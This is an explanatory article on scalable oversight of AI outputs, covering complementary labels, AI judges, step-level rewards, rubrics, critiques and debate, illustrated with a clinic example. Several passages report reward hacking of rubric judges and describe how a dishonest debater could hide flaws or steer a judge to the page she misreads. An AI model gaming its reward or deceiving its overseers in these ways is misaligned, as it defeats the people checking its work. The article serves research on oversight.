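In the smaller set of financial reports, a "no" added little information. The standard errors are consistent with about 31 full labels and 465 complementary ones, the split expected from asking about one of 16 industries at random. Adding the 465 "no" replies reduced the standard error only from 7.1 to 6.5 points. On the medical abstracts, where there were fewer categories and the system was more accurate, the complementary labels did almost as well as the full ones, though there were about four times as many complementary labels.

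In these tests, a program, not specialists, generated the complementary labels from the known answers, so no label was wrong and no two fields overlapped. The tests confirm the mathematics, but they can't show how often a real cardiologist would wrongly rule out heart disease. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased and noisy complementary labels, which the clinic might need.

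Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended tasks can be turned into a choice from a fixed list. For example, when nobody knows the cause of a software fault, the engineers responsible for each component can say whether their component caused it.

### Using "no" replies to choose between agents

An accuracy estimate can also guide the design of a system. Yin and colleagues used two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, in which a language model proposes workflows for answering questions, tests them and builds on the best-scoring ones. One workflow that ADAS found for the medical abstracts first lists the medical principles in the text, then uses the list to classify the abstract.

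These programs normally score each workflow by its accuracy on questions with known answers. Yin and colleagues instead scored it from complementary labels, using q itself in one variant and the corrected accuracy, (K − 1)q − (K − 2), in the other. They report that the resulting workflows beat seven kinds of hand-designed workflow on all three sets of questions.

| Questions | ADAS, scored by q | ADAS, scored by corrected accuracy | AFlow, scored by q | AFlow, scored by corrected accuracy |
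|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 47.2% | 42.4% | 47.2% | 47.2% |
| MATH | 88.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% | 86.8% |
| Medical abstracts | 61.6% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 68.9% |

The main comparison uses whichever variant did better, which favours the automated search. For ADAS, the choice of variant changed the result by four to six points.

Yin and colleagues attribute the gaps to noise because the correction multiplies the variance of q by (K − 1)². But the correction stretches real differences between workflows by the same factor as the noise. Corrected accuracy rises linearly with q, so both variants rank any set of workflows in the same order when given the same labels. The gaps must have another cause, such as chance differences between searches or the way the programs use the size of a score when they propose the next workflow.

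The scores were rough. The search on GPQA used 88 questions with one complementary label each, so the estimated accuracy of a workflow that is right 47% of the time has a standard error of 12 points. Comparing workflows on the same questions removes some of that noise, but the search could still easily prefer the worse of two similar workflows. The experiment is encouraging evidence that "no" replies can guide a search, but it only weakly indicates how well they do so.

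### Asking about the system's own answer

When the clinic is testing a single system, it can avoid most of this noise by matching the specialist to the system's answer instead of choosing one at random. If the system answers "infection", the clinic sends the case to the infection specialist, whose "yes" or "no" shows whether the system was right. Each reply is then as good as a full label for measuring accuracy and needs no correction for K. Yin and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it needs only the specialists they already assume.

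After a "no", the clinic can also keep asking the other specialists until it knows the cause. The table gives the number of questions needed to match 100 full labels, assuming that specialists make no mistakes and that the remaining options are equally likely when the system is wrong.

| Who gets the question | 4 options, system right 80% of the time | 16 options, system right 20% of the time | Can the replies mark other systems? |
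|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist per case, chosen at random | 215 | 1,320 | Yes |
| The specialist for the system's answer | 100 | 100 | Not after a "no", if they give a different answer |
| The same, then others until the cause is known | 133 | 735 | Yes |

If each case gets only one question and the clinic wants to test many systems, random routing is the better choice. The clinic can use the same 215 replies to measure every system, including ones built later. If the specialists judged one system's answers instead, a "no" can mark only systems that gave the same answer. The formula for random questions doesn't help either, because the first system's mistakes determined which options the specialists ruled out. An agent search has the same problem, since it keeps producing new workflows after the specialists have finished answering.

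Follow-up questions remove that advantage but take several rounds. In the four-option example, the clinic could get 100 full labels from 133 questions and use them for any system. Random routing takes more questions but only one round. It also hides the system's answer, which could influence the specialist, and divides the work evenly. Routing by the system's answer would send most cases to one specialist if the system's answer was often "infection".

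### Adding AI verdicts to a few human ones

An AI judge could read all 1,000 records, but its verdicts may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human verdicts with a large set of AI verdicts and uses the cases that both have judged to correct the bias. The estimated accuracy is

h + λ(a_rest − a_sample)

Here h is the share of a random sample that the specialists approve, a_sample is the share of the same sample that the AI judge approves, and a_rest is the share of the other cases that the AI judge approves. λ sets how much the AI verdicts count. If λ is zero, the clinic uses only the specialists' verdicts.

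Suppose the specialists judge 100 of the 1,000 cases and the AI judge covers all of them. On the 100 cases that both judge, both approve 76 diagnoses and both reject 10. The AI judge alone approves 10, and the specialists alone approve 4, so the specialists approve 80% and the AI judge 86%. On the other 900 cases, the AI judge approves 82%.

1. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the best λ as the covariance of the two sets of verdicts, divided by the variance of the AI verdicts times 1 + 100/900. The covariance is 0.76 − 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.072 and the variance is 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120, so λ is 0.54.
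2. The estimate is 80% + 0.54 × (82% − 86%) = 77.8%. The AI judge approved more of the sample than of the other cases, which suggests that the sample was slightly easy.
3. The standard error falls from 4.0 points to 3.5.

The clinic would have needed about 132 specialist verdicts to get the same precision without the AI judge. The 900 extra AI verdicts therefore replaced about 32 specialist verdicts, even though the AI judge agreed with the specialists on 86% of the cases they both judged.

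When there are far more AI verdicts than human ones, the share of human verdicts saved is about the square of the correlation between the two. The correlation in the example is 0.52, which gives 27%. The actual saving is 24%, because there were only 900 other cases. A judge that is consistently too generous can still be useful, because the formula removes any constant bias. Even a judge that tends to approve what the specialists reject would save some work.

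Many AI judges save fewer human verdicts. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as people in 68.34% of comparisons between chatbots. If both choose each side about equally often, the correlation between their verdicts is 0.37, and using the AI verdicts reduces the number of human verdicts needed by about 13%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, prove more generally that if the AI judge is no more accurate at the task than the system it is judging, no method of correcting its bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. Developers of the most capable models will often face this limit because they have no better model to use as a judge. Dorner and colleagues found even smaller reductions in practice.

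An AI judge is most useful for comparing two systems when its verdicts show the same differences between them as people's verdicts do. A judge that gives both systems the same verdict on nearly every case saves little human labelling, even if most of those verdicts are right. Gao and colleagues tested prediction-powered comparisons on six collections of machine translations. The comparisons needed fewer human scores than human evaluation alone, and generally worked better when people judged both systems on the same texts. For small samples, where the usual confidence intervals can be unreliable, Gao and colleagues provide a test that doesn't assume bell-curve errors.

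The specialists' 100 cases must be a random sample. If the clinic sends them the cases where the AI judge's answers seem least certain, the simple formula no longer corrects the bias properly. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) and several other recent works extend the method to cases chosen based on earlier replies.

Trainee doctors could give the cheap verdicts instead of an AI system, judging all 1,000 records while specialists judge 100 of them. The formula is the same. Either way, the clinic is estimating how often the specialists would say "yes", so any mistakes the specialists make remain in the result.

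## Splitting an output into questions people can answer

The estimates so far assume that somebody can say whether the system's whole answer is right. When an explanation spans several fields, perhaps no single specialist can judge all of it. The clinic can instead ask yes/no questions about the parts and combine the replies. For patient 417, a radiologist could say whether the description of the scan is correct, an immunologist whether the interpretation of the antibody test is correct, and a pharmacist whether the doses are safe.

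Splitting an output works only if someone can judge each part without judging the rest, and the verdicts on the parts together settle whether the whole is right. Having specialists each rule one cause in or out meets both conditions, provided the list of causes is complete. Splitting up an explanation meets them less easily, because the scan, the test and the doses can all be right even when the diagnosis doesn't follow from them.

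### Verdicts on reasoning steps

When a language model reasons its way to an answer, the steps are natural parts to ask about. Developers use verdicts on them to train a step-level reward model, also called a process reward model:

1. A language model writes solutions with each step on its own line.
2. People mark each step as correct or incorrect, and stop at the first mistake.
3. The developers train a second model to predict these marks from the problem and the steps so far.
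4. To score a new solution, they multiply the predicted probabilities that its steps are correct.

If three steps get probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60, the solution's score is their product, 0.56, and the third step is the place to look for a mistake. Developers can use the score to pick the best of many solutions or as a reward in training.

In the best-known test, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 maths problems. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether solutions' final answers were right. Each model then picked the best of many solutions to new problems. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, the step-level model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer gave 61.3%.

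The two models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models trained on identical solutions. To save money, they used the large step-level model instead of people to label the solutions. Training on step labels again gave better results, regardless of the number of solutions.

Step labels add information to a correct/wrong verdict only when the solution is wrong, by showing where the first mistake is. If a solution has ten steps and the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of them, its position adds log2 10 = 3.3 bits. Marking the position takes little extra work when a person already has to read line by line to find out whether the solution is wrong. In maths, though, software can check the final answer, so the comparison was between expensive step labels and almost free verdicts.

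Lightman and colleagues got more from each label by mostly showing people wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly. In the simulation, this made each label about 2.6 times as useful as a label on a randomly chosen solution. Retraining the selection model as labels came in was unstable and brought no improvement, although it should have helped.

Step-level supervision has had mixed results since then. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that DeepSeek tried it early in the development of its R1 reasoning model and gave it up. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, so the steps did not meet the condition that somebody can judge them. They also concluded that a learned judge of steps inevitably leads to reward hacking, where a model gets high scores by exploiting flaws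 in the reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) also describes this problem with a learned reward for the helpfulness of answers.

Results from 2026 are more favourable to step-level rewards. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a model trained with step-level rewards to analyse data scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, ahead of a model trained on outcomes alone. The outcome-only model stopped improving after about 200 training steps, as its attempts became too alike. *VeriGate* (2026) describes the remaining difficulty as adding the detail of step scores while keeping the reliability of a checked outcome.

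People now supply fewer of the step labels. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) lists replacements, including automatically built labels, estimates based on how an attempt turned out, and formal verification tools. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to judge both the steps and the outcome, but rewards it only for judging the outcome correctly. A developer who can check final answers should probably try these methods before paying people to mark steps. The clinic usually can't check final answers cheaply, but it could have specialists mark only every few steps, a compromise that *The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses.

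### Rubrics

Many answers have no clear steps. For these, a rubric can list criteria for a good answer, each worth some points, and an evaluator says whether the answer meets each one. A rubric for patient 417 might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Does the explanation meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an autoimmune disease as the likely cause | 10 | Yes |
| Cites the positive antibody test | 7 | No |
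| Refers the patient to an immunologist | 5 | Yes |
| Recommends antibiotics without signs of infection | −8 | No |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula for the score:

score = (points for good things present + points for bad things avoided) / total points, ignoring minus signs

Here that is (10 + 5 + 8) / 30 = 0.77. A blank page would score 8/30 = 0.27 for recommending nothing harmful.

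A specialist has to write the criteria, but someone with less training, or an AI judge, may be able to check outputs against them. Like a full label, a rubric also remains useful for grading later versions of the system.

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a large medical example. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Physicians checked AI answers against 34 of the criteria that apply to many conversations, and disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewording the criteria would probably not have helped much.

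OpenAI also tested GPT-4.1 as a grader. It scored 0.709 on macro F1, a measure that gives equal weight to recognising criteria that an answer meets and criteria it doesn't. A perfect grader would score 1, and one that marked every criterion as met would score about 0.44 on these data. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the topic. On the shared criteria, the AI grader therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed among themselves. The test did not cover the tens of thousands of criteria written for single conversations.

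### Training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested whether rubrics make a better training signal than a single overall score. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, using rewards from an AI judge. The table shows the model's score on 1,000 HealthBench conversations held out of training.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
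| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| A score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer for the judge | 31.7% |
| The same, with a rubric that an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| The same, with a rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
| The same, with a rubric that an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A rubric added 12 points to the plain score when it was based on an expert answer and about eight when it wasn't. In all these rubric results, the judge read the whole list of criteria and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up separate yes/no verdicts with fixed weights, which did worse overall. Their experiment is therefore better evidence for writing the criteria down than for adding up separate verdicts.

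The test also favoured rubrics, because HealthBench uses them for marking. On a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method's relative gain over the plain score was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

The fixed weights may have been the weak point. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) use a method from exam scoring that treats each yes or no as evidence about an answer's overall quality and gives more weight to criteria that separate good answers from bad ones. Across four datasets, this beat ordinary rubric training by 1.7 points. When the method also chose which criteria to check, it needed only half the checks to come within 0.1 points of ordinary training with every criterion checked. AI judges gave the verdicts, but the clinic could use the same method to save specialists' time.

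### Splitting a task again and again

Some tasks are so large that the parts need splitting too. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels that averaged more than 100,000 words. They estimated that judging a summary against the whole book would cost over 50 times as much as their method, which worked like this:

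1. Software cuts the book into passages, and the model summarises each one.
2. Software joins the summaries of about ten passages, and the model summarises the result.
3. This repeats until one summary covers the book.
4. At each level, people write sample summaries or pick the better of two, and the model trains on what they provide. They look only at the text the model was given, which above the lowest level is a set of summaries.

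Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular new books and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Human-written summaries were much better on average, and the model's often read like lists of events.

The method is a simple form of iterated amplification, which Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018. In that scheme, a person answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and passing them to copies of an AI model. Developers train the model to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model then helps the person with harder questions. Wu and colleagues split books in a fixed way and never trained a model to go straight from a book to its summary. They showed that people can supervise a long task in pieces, but didn't test whether a model can keep improving through repeated rounds of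 amplification.

### How errors add up

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single level, because a mistake about one passage can carry through every level above it. Errors accumulate even when the parts don't depend on one another. If the clinic asks 20 questions about an explanation and each verdict is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are right is

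0.95²⁰ = 0.36

If the clinic approves an explanation only when all 20 parts pass, it will reject 64% of the explanations that have no faults. To approve 95% of them, its verdicts on individual parts would need to be right 99.7% of the time.

Repeating some of the checks is usually easier than finding such reliable specialists. With three independent verdicts on each part, the majority is wrong only 0.7% of the time, so all 20 majority verdicts are right about 86% of the time. The clinic can save work by asking a third specialist only if the first two disagree, and can save more by asking for further opinions only after a "no". The table assumes that specialists miss faults as often as they invent them.

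| Checks on each part | Answers needed for a faultless explanation | Faultless explanations approved | Explanations with one faulty part approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 36% | 1.9% |
| Two, and a third if they disagree | 42 | 86% | 0.6% |
| One, and a majority of three after a "no" | 22 | 91% | 4.8% |

Rechecking only the "no" replies recovers most of the good explanations that were wrongly rejected and takes only two extra answers, but it more than doubles the share of faulty ones that get through. This may be acceptable when the clinic is collecting training examples. If a patient's treatment depends on the verdict, the 42 answers are probably worth collecting. These figures are all too optimistic if specialists make the same mistakes as each other.

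Errors do less harm when the clinic adds up points instead of requiring every part to pass. If an explanation meets 16 of 20 equally weighted criteria and verdicts are right 95% of the time, its score averages 77% instead of 80% and is typically within about five points of that average. But when points are added up, several minor merits can make up for a dangerous fault. *V-Rubrics* (2026) avoids this by letting certain faults cancel all other credit.

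Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) propose an intermediate rule in *ClinConsensus* that gives a medical answer no credit until it meets 10 of its 30 criteria. The 11 AI models they tested met 40% to 52% of the criteria but scored 18% to 33% under this rule. Most of that difference comes from the formula, since an answer that meets 15 criteria gets 50% by the simple count and 29% under the rule. Zheng and colleagues interpret the difference as a persistent gap in how well the answers cover what matters.

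### When every part passes and the whole is bad

Some faults show only when the parts are considered together. Wu and colleagues' model summarised a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, in which a man asks for the heroine's hand, as a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes it clear that he was asking for a dance. The model had summaries of the earlier passages, but they weren't enough to prevent the mistake. At the clinic, two drugs that are each safe alone may be dangerous together.

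The clinic can add a question about how the drugs interact, but it can't ask about every combination, since 20 parts form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. An AI system could help by pointing out the combination that matters, which is part of the idea behind debate. The clinic can also measure how often the checks miss a fault by paying a team of specialists to judge a random sample of passing explanations, each as a whole. If all 60 in a sample are sound, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of passing explanations have a fault that the checks missed.

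People can also leave out a criterion that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a language model on medical rubrics, using a fairly reliable AI judge, and then asked three stronger AI judges to compare it with the original model. These judges preferred the trained model on 86% of requests when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

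The rubrics help to explain this result, because about 90% of their weight was on things an answer should contain and only 9% on things it should avoid, such as false claims. It is easier to list facts that belong in an answer than all the ways it could mislead. With these weights, a model that adds more facts gains points even if some are wrong. HealthBench is somewhat better balanced, at 76% and 23%. Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they found a correlation and didn't test whether different weights would prevent the decline. They also had no human judges in this comparison.

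Models don't always become long-winded, either. In *Autorubric* (2026), a model trained on about seven expert-checked criteria per request met all of them on 30 of 81 test requests, up from 21, while its answers became a third shorter. One way to deal with missing criteria is to add new ones as the model's behaviour changes, as *DR Tulu* (2025) does with its "evolving rubrics". After each round of training, the clinic could have a specialist read some of the highest-scoring explanations and write criteria for any faults in them.

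Even a good list of criteria fails if the model can satisfy the judge without meeting them. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker AI judge in the medical training, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria it newly marked as met early on, and 65% by the end. The model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain. With the more reliable judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%, and the score kept rising.

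The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, assumed something the answer didn't state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. The clinic could prevent some of the partial matches by splitting "cites the antibody test and explains what it means" into two questions. It could also ask the evaluator to quote the sentence that meets each criterion, which would make unstated points easier to catch.

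Physicians don't write for a checklist either. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer the study's medical cases, other physicians found the answers met only 34% of the criteria, a smaller share than the AI models' answers met. A different grader scored the AI models' answers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if the clinic's own specialists would score badly on its rubric, the clinic should find out whether their answers are missing something important or the rubric gives points for things patients don't need.

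## Using AI critiques and debate to support a human verdict

The clinic can also help one specialist judge the whole explanation instead of splitting it into smaller questions for several specialists. A second AI system could point out a possible fault in the explanation, or two systems could argue about whether it is right. The specialist still answers yes or no, so her answer can't carry more than one bit, but it may come closer to that limit if she knows where to look.

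### Testing the help on people who know less

Researchers can test whether the help works only if somebody knows the right answers. If the clinic's best specialists can't judge an explanation, they can't tell whether a critique led them to the right verdict. Researchers therefore choose judges who know less than they do, give them help from an AI system, and check their verdicts against an answer key. The results show how far the help makes up for what the judges lack. This design is called sandwiching, because the AI system's ability lies between that of the judges and that of the experts.

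In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a science-fiction story that only the AI debaters could read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead asked members of the public about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Other researchers use a weaker AI model as the judge, which is cheaper but doesn't show whether people would respond the same way.

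A judge who can't see the story lacks information, but may reason as well as the debaters. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future systems may also reason better than their supervisors. A quotation that is enough to decide the question for someone who hasn't read the story may not help someone who can't follow the argument.

### Critiques

A critic is a model that reads a request and an output and writes down what may be wrong with the output. Developers can train a critic to imitate criticisms that people have written. They can also put known faults into good outputs and reward the critic for finding them, or reward it for convincing a judge of the right verdict. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that a critic can learn from being rewarded for convincing a judge, but slowly, perhaps because their AI judge was erratic and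 hard to convince.

The specialist then decides whether the alleged fault is real and, if so, whether it makes the explanation unacceptable. Suppose 20 of 100 explanations have a serious fault, and the critic flags 15 of those along with 20 of the 80 sound ones. Reading all 100 records at 10 minutes each would take the specialist 1,000 minutes. If she can check each of the 35 allegations correctly in two minutes, she finds 15 of the 20 faults in 70 minutes. If she accepts every allegation without checking, she also rejects 20 sound explanations. Either way, she misses the five faulty explanations that the critic did not flag.

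Saunders and others reported in 2022 that people found more flaws in summaries when a model's critiques pointed them out, and McAleese and others reported a similar benefit for computer code in 2024. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal summarise this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) and note that critics can also invent problems. They add that larger models became better critics but also wrote outputs that were harder to criticise, so better models don't automatically make checking easier.

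Newer AI critics find important faults but still raise many false alarms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of 82 papers from the Nature family of journals. According to *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human review. However, its individual criticisms were less often correct, and AI reviews repeated one another much more than human reviews did.

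A test with known errors gave much worse results. It contained 91 errors from 83 published papers, all confirmed by the papers' authors. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* reports that no model found more than 21.1% of them, and that at most 6.1% of any model's allegations were correct. At that rate, someone would have to check about 16 allegations to confirm one error. Some of the other 15 might be real errors that nobody had recorded. The test dates from 2025, so current models may do better.

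Elasky and colleagues examined when a critic helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For comparison, the judge saw only the first model's defence of its own solution. In three of five combinations of models, the critic raised the judge's macro F1 (the measure used earlier for the HealthBench grader) by 7 to 16 percentage points, and the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions without rejecting many more of the right ones. In the other two combinations, the critic made no difference.

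In the combinations where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the others, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to repeat its claims without checking them. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the clinic can easily test both conditions on solved cases before it pays for a critic. Elasky and colleagues also let the critic and the first model answer each other's arguments, but a single critique gave almost all of the benefit.

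A shared critique can also make people's verdicts less independent. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a test in which four people read the same AI critique of a conference paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The four original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The test covered only one paper, so the difference could be chance. But if five specialists agree because they all read the same critique, their agreement is much weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

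### How a debate works

A critic can be wrong, and the specialist may not be able to tell. In a debate, another model can answer the criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, and Khan and colleagues ran it like this:

1. Two copies of a model each get one of two possible answers to defend.
2. Both write an argument of up to 150 words at the same time. They can quote the story, and software marks the quotations that match the text exactly.
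3. Each reads the other's argument and writes another. The debate ends after three rounds.
4. The judge reads the arguments, picks an answer and says how confident they are.

In principle, a debate can also narrow a very large claim to one that a person can check. Suppose patient 417's record has 1,024 pages, and the clinic's system claims that nothing in it rules out a certain drug. An opposing system says that something does. The specialist doesn't have time to read the record.

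The opponent first says which half of the record contains the problem, leaving 512 pages. It then picks half of those, leaving 256, and continues until one page is left:

1,024 → 512 → 256 → 128 → 64 → 32 → 16 → 8 → 4 → 2 → 1

After these ten choices, the specialist reads that page and says whether it rules out the drug. An opponent that knows of a page that does can lead her to it, and if there is no such page, the opponent loses whichever one it picks. So when both systems play as well as possible, her verdict on one page settles the claim about all 1,024. If only one page ruled out the drug and she picked a page at random, she would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

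For other claims, both systems have choices to make. If the first system claims that the record explains every symptom, the opponent can pick the symptom that seems hardest to explain, and the first system then has to pick the page that explains it. Debates about code could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an argument about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a software library is in use. A person can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

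### What the theory proves

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of yes/no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a fixed number of moves. Examining every line of play could take longer than the age of the universe, but two expert debaters can play the game, and the judge only has to see who won. Computer scientists believe PSPACE contains many problems that the judge couldn't solve alone in a reasonable time.

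The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always make the best move, and that the judge always answers the small final question correctly. Real models and judges don't meet these conditions.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how much the judge has to read under similar assumptions. For a tree of ten binary choices that ends in a yes/no fact, the judge has to read at most 11 bits, ten for the choices and one for the fact. In another version, one debater writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to a wrong step. With about a million steps, the judge has to read at most 23 bits, 20 to locate the step and three to check it. People read sentences and pages rather than bits, so these figures don't convert directly into minutes.

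A debate needs a judge who is reliable even on the pages she is most likely to misread. In the previous section, errors added up because somebody had to judge every part. In a debate, the specialist judges only one page, but a dishonest opponent can choose which. If she reads 1,023 pages correctly but always mistakes an outdated allergy note for a current one, the opponent can lead her to that note every time. She would then reach the wrong verdict about the drug, even though her accuracy on random pages would be almost perfect.

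### When nobody can find the flaw

The opponent also has to know where the flaw is. Suppose the first system defends a wrong diagnosis with an argument of 1,024 steps, one of which is false. The opponent may have good evidence that the diagnosis is wrong but no idea which step is false. If it guesses at each of the ten choices, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false step. Otherwise, the specialist finds nothing wrong and the wrong diagnosis wins.

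The obfuscated-arguments problem is that a dishonest debater can break an easy question into parts so difficult that no one can find the mistake, even if both debaters know there is one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this happened, without anyone planning it, in experiments that Barnes reported in 2020.

They propose a different protocol, called prover-estimator debate:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
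2. The estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The debate continues with that smaller claim.

The estimator can defeat a flawed argument without identifying the false claim. Suppose an argument needs 20 independent claims to be true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 95%. The chance that all 20 are true is then 36%, as with the 20 verdicts in the previous section. If the prover can't show that any of the 20 probabilities is too low, the argument fails.

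An honest prover can lose in the same way if all 20 claims are true but it can't show that each is more than 95% likely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest prover only if it can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument based on several independent pieces of evidence for the same diagnosis would be more stable than a chain of 20 necessary steps.

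An honest estimator can win on average against a false argument, even if the argument is unstable, without needing much more computing power than the prover. The protocol therefore rejects some good arguments to avoid accepting bad ones. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the current version corrects. The proof does not cover how well people would judge such a debate.

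### Experiments with human judges

The table compares debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single AI system that defends one answer, whether it is right or wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both on claims about COVID-19. The figures are for judges who accepted the scientific consensus. Where there are two starting figures, the first is for the judges who then read a debate.

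| Study | Accuracy without help | After a debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 64% and 63% | 71% | 56% |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 41% and 51% | 58% | 49% |

The judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment gained by far the most. They chose between two answers, so assuming their mistakes were split equally between the two, each verdict carried about 0.03 bits without help, 0.24 bits after consultancy and 0.47 bits after a debate. The debaters could quote passages the judges had never seen, and the judges knew which quotations were genuine. When judges were wrong after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

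Carro and colleagues set a harder test. Their debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no verified quotations, and the researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. This explains how accuracy before the debate could be below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages work out to 38 of 92 people being right before the debate and 53 afterwards.

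That is good evidence that debate corrected some false beliefs. But with 92 people, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from about 48% to 68%, so the judges may have ended up no better than chance. At 58% accuracy, a verdict carries only about 0.02 bits of information. The final gap between debate and consultancy was nine percentage points, with a standard error of nearly eight, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that debate produces better verdicts.

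In the COVID-19 experiment, debate helped judges whose beliefs already agreed with the scientific consensus more than it helped sceptical judges, who had the most to correct. It did make the sceptical judges less overconfident.

Consultancy is also a rather weak alternative. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, but the clinic would probably not buy a system that was wrong that often. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that this arrangement can encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too readily. Some of debate's lead over consultancy may therefore come from how researchers set up the comparison.

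In two of these experiments, confident judges were more often right. Khan and colleagues found that judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of their verdicts after a debate, and that 94% of those verdicts were right. When Carro and colleagues kept only the verdicts rated at least 85 out of 100 for confidence, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but they discarded nearly three-quarters of the verdicts. The clinic could therefore ask for a confidence rating with each yes or no and send the doubtful cases to someone more expert.

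### When debate has not helped

Debate has helped less when the judge can see everything the debaters can. In 2024, Kenton and others tested weak AI judges on maths, programming, logic and image tasks. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when the debaters had no extra information, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Elasky and colleagues infer from such studies that some of the gains in experiments that hide the story from the judge come from finding evidence rather than from better checking.

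Poor debaters are another possible reason for failure. In experiments from 2022, debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. A 2023 study had more success with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4. Khan and colleagues got their positive result by having stronger models write 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive one.

Newer AI judges don't benefit reliably either. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. These models often had the right answer before the debate, which limited how much it could improve their accuracy and made it more likely to mislead them. These results are a reason to test a cheap model before replacing the clinic's human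 judges with it.

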